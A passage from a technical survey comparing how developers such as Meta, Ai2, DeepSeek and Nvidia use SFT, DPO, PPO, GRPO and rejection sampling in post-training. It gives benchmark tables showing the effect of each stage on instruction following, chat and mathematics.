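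Meta also tried PPO and reports, without giving figures, that DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially on the checkable constraints of IFEval. Ivison and colleagues' results also imply that PPO trailed DPO on IFEval, so Meta's report conflicts with the academic comparisons less than it appears to.

Meta's work on code shows two ways imitation can fail at scale. Training the largest model (405 billion parameters) on its own generated data did not help and could make it worse. Meta then ran the generated programs, let the model correct its errors, and kept only the dialogues whose code passed every check. A strict filter for code quality also lowered benchmark scores, because it mostly removed hard problems. Meta recovered the loss by revising answers to the hardest problems until they passed. Rejection sampling on Chaudhry's counting puzzle had a similar bias towards easy problems.

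### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: scores after each stage

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its data and code along with its models, and it tests more of its choices than most developers do. The recipe in *Tulu 3* has three stages: SFT, DPO, and PPO with verifiable rewards. Ai2 chose DPO for the second stage after a trial on the UltraFeedback data:

| Method | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 55.7 |
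| SimPO | 2 | 51.8–52.9 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5–55.5 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| DPO, normalised for length | 6 | 46.8–57.3 |

Only the length-normalised version of DPO beat the SFT model, and it also had the most runs. Its scores varied by more than ten points depending on the settings, far more than the differences between the algorithms' best scores.

In a later trial, Ai2 compared DPO and PPO on the same prompts. PPO scored slightly lower and took 28 hours on two machines, against 4 hours on one for DPO, or 14 times the machine time. Ai2 had trained PPO's reward model only once, without tuning it, and says that more work might have raised PPO's score. It kept PPO for the last stage, where programs checked the answers to about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with explicit constraints. Adding a reward model's score to the programs' check made the results worse.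 According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), Ai2's next model, OLMo 2, went through the same three stages.

For *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 replaced PPO with a version of GRPO that has no KL penalty and does not divide by the standard deviation. It also added open-ended chat to the last stage, where another language model scores each answer between 0 and 1. The table covers the two Instruct models, which answer without a long chain of reasoning. AlpacaEval 2 measures open-ended chat, controlling for answer length, and IFBench tests whether models follow constraints that did not appear in training.

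| Model and stage | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | IFBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SFT | 21.8 | 81.7 | 27.4 | 65.1 |
| 7B, then DPO | 43.3 | 82.0 | 29.3 | 79.6 |
| 7B, then reinforcement learning | 40.9 | 85.6 | 32.3 | 87.3 |
| 32B, SFT | 42.2 | 87.7 | 29.7 | 74.4 |
| 32B, then DPO | 69.7 | 87.3 | 36.3 | 86.6 |
| 32B, then reinforcement learning | 59.8 | 88.8 | 39.7 | 93.4 |

DPO accounts for the whole gain in chat. Reinforcement learning improved the models' mathematics and handling of constraints, but lowered the chat score by 2.4 points at 7B and 9.9 at 32B. Repeated evaluations of one model typically differ by about 1.2 points on this test, so evaluation noise does not explain the 9.9-point drop. The 32B Think model, which reasons at length before answering, showed the same trade-off. When Ai2 extended the model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, its IFBench score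 rose from 47.6 to 68.1 and its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1. "Instruction following" therefore covers at least two skills, and training that improves one can make the other worse.

Ai2 also ran a comparison much like AlpacaFarm's between FeedME and DPO. It took preferred answers from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, and rejected answers from a very weak one, Qwen3 0.6B. It started from a 7B Think model that had been through SFT and averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further fine-tuning on the preferred answers lowered this average to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

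The result supports the idea that a negative gradient can improve a model using answers that are no longer worth imitating. But it does not exactly replicate AlpacaFarm's. Ai2 suspects that the preferred answers were worse than the examples the model had already learned from, which would put imitation at a disadvantage that FeedME did not have. DPO's gain also came from reasoning and code. The model's IFEval score fell from 79.7 to 76.0 with fine-tuning and to 75.2 with DPO.

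Another Ai2 experiment left out one stage at a time, again with a 7B Think model.

| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 77.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 82.3 |

Each of the two later stages improved scores on average, and using both improved them most. On IFEval, all of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Each score comes from one evaluation, so differences of a point or less mean little.

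It is surprising that these pairs worked so well, because in the academic comparisons DPO worked better on the model's own answers. A large difference in quality within each pair may make up for the answers coming from other models. When Ai2 used strong models for both answers, its Instruct model scored 55.4 on average, no better than with the older OLMo 2 data (55.5). Including weak models and always rejecting the worst answer raised the score to 57.4, and adding the pairs from the large and small Qwen models raised it to 60.4. Ai2 fixed all these pairs before training, so the tests can't show whether pairs generated during training would have worked better.

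### Where other recent recipes train instruction following

*Olmo 3* applies DPO before reinforcement learning, whereas *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on open models with about 8 and 70 billion parameters, applies it afterward. Reinforcement learning raised the smaller Apertus model's IFEval score by 5.6 points and the larger model's by 7.3, so both developers credit it with a gain on checkable constraints despite ordering the stages differently. For the larger model, reinforcement learning cut the average chat answer from 367 tokens to 253, and DPO then lengthened it to 495. To guard against such lengthening in *Olmo 3*, Ai2 kept the two answers in each chat pair within 100 tokens of each other.

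The table below adds recipes from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *ZGCM-1* (2026), *Rufus-Air* (2026) and three Nvidia reports, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) here means training against a learned reward model.

| Report | Stage that trains general instruction following | Method and reward |
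|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Super*, April | Last of three reinforcement-learning stages | RLHF, after training with verifiable rewards |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, June | A separate expert model for instructions | SFT, then GRPO with a reward model for that domain |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, June | One stage shared with mathematics, code, safety and other tasks | GRPO with 16 answers per prompt |
| *ZGCM-1*, September | SFT | Imitation of filtered examples; reinforcement learning only for single domains such as mathematics |
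| *Rufus-Air*, September | SFT, then the fourth and eighth of eight stages | Reinforcement learning on instructions, then RLHF for qualities no program can check |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, October | One stage shared with other tasks | A checker or a reward model, depending on the task |

Most of these developers use reinforcement learning for general instructions, and most of those that name an algorithm name GRPO. They disagree about whether preference training needs its own stage, and Nvidia has done it both ways within a year. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* put RLHF at the end, although, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the earlier reinforcement learning already included chat and instruction following. By October 2026 Nvidia was applying both kinds of reward in one stage for its larger models. For a smaller model, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B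 24GB* (2026), it ran RLHF first and trained tool use afterwards.

Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments with chat and mathematics give some support to mixing tasks. Nvidia combined tasks in *Nemotron 3 Super* so that each update would reflect all of them. In a 7B Think model from Ai2, reinforcement learning on constraints alone raised the IFEval score but lowered the AlpacaEval score, and mixing tasks prevented that drop. However, the 32B Instruct model lost ten points on AlpacaEval even with a mixture.

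### Rejection sampling as a source of examples

Developers of released models often combine expert iteration with another training method, although academic comparisons treat it as an alternative to PPO or GRPO. Meta trained Llama 2 with rejection sampling, a form of expert iteration, and then PPO. For Llama 3, it used rejection sampling before DPO in every round.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, had it between two stages of reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, summarises its recipe:

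1. Fine-tune on a small set of worked reasoning.
2. Train with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.
3. Sample answers from the resulting model, keep the best ones and use them for a new round of SFT.
4. Train with reinforcement learning again.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) adds that the third step used about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, and that DeepSeek included the 200,000 to improve writing, role-play and other general skills. Rejection sampling preserved what the model had learned through reinforcement learning, in a form that DeepSeek could mix with ordinary examples. *What Broke & Why* describes a similar sequence for Qwen3: a first round of SFT, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a stage that fuses abilities, and finally general reinforcement learning.

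The selected answers can come from a model other than the one being trained. For Olmo 3's Think models, Ai2 used another model, QwQ-32B, to generate up to 16 solutions to each of many coding problems, and kept those that passed tests. It did the same for instructions with checkable constraints. For some financial research tasks in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, Nvidia had teacher models solve each question, then assigned the question to SFT or reinforcement learning according to its difficulty.

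Developers usually train on selected examples first and then use reinforcement learning. This order fits Tajwar and colleagues' theory, since the examples can make rare good answers common enough for the model to sample, and reinforcement learning can then make them reliable. In R1's loop, the improved model also writes better examples for the next round of imitation.

DeepSeek has since moved to a different kind of imitation. For DeepSeek-V4, it trained separate experts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and other domains, then combined them in one model. It trains the combined model on fresh samples of that model's own answers, minimising the backward KL divergence from the experts. This lowers the probability of answers that the experts would avoid. Backward KL also helped in Sessa and colleagues' experiments.

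### Why the recipes do not give a ranking

The reports are broadly consistent with AlpacaFarm's findings. None lists Quark or reward conditioning as a training stage, and developers use well-rated answers mainly as SFT data. Every developer here except OpenAI in its FeedME period follows imitation with a method that has a negative gradient.

Developers' choices differ most clearly from the academic results on PPO. It tied with DPO or narrowly beat it in most of the academic comparisons, but Meta and Ai2 both preferred DPO for training on preferences. Machine time explains part of this. PPO needs 14 times as much as DPO, so it has to be clearly better to justify the difference, and Ai2 could have used the same time to try many more datasets and settings with DPO. GRPO may also be popular partly because it is convenient to use one algorithm for mathematics, code and chat. Online DPO did about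 as well as GRPO on chat in Lanchantin and colleagues' tests, but it is not among the training stages in these reports.

Generating the answers takes a lot of compute, whichever algorithm learns from them. For the 32B Think model, Ai2 used 20 machines to generate answers and 8 to train on them. A team with efficient generation software can run reinforcement learning for longer, so its results will reflect the engineering as well as the method.

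The effects of other choices are even harder to separate from those of the algorithm. Meta averaged the weights of models trained with different data and settings. Ai2 chose its final Instruct models partly by average score and partly by a "vibe test", in which staff read the answers. After DPO, it 
chose a model with shorter answers over one with higher benchmark scores. It found that the chosen model ended up better after reinforcement learning, although a benchmark comparison right after DPO would have favored the other model.

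Developers also borrow from one another's recipes. Llama 3's repeated rounds came from Llama 2, OLMo 2's stages came from Tülu 3, and Ai2 dropped the KL penalty from Olmo 3 partly because other teams had done so. Ten similar recipes may therefore rest on only two or three original experiments, some of them unpublished.
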